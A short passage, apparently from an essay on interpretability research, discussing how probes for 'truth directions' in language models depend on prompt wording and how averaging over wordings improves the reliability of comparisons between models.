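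Noël didn't test truth, deception or moral judgement, though researchers construct truth directions in the same way. Poulis and colleagues provide more direct evidence about truth. They compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. But probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another, so asking for a judgement mattered more than the exact wording.

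More examples with the same wording won't fix this. With one pair of wordings, Noël estimates the reliability of comparisons between models at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate rises only to 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.54 with unlimited wordings. Averaging over wordings also makes the direction less specific to its prompts. If the wording-specific parts are independent, averaging over six wordings on each side cuts their share of the variance from about 70% to about 30%.
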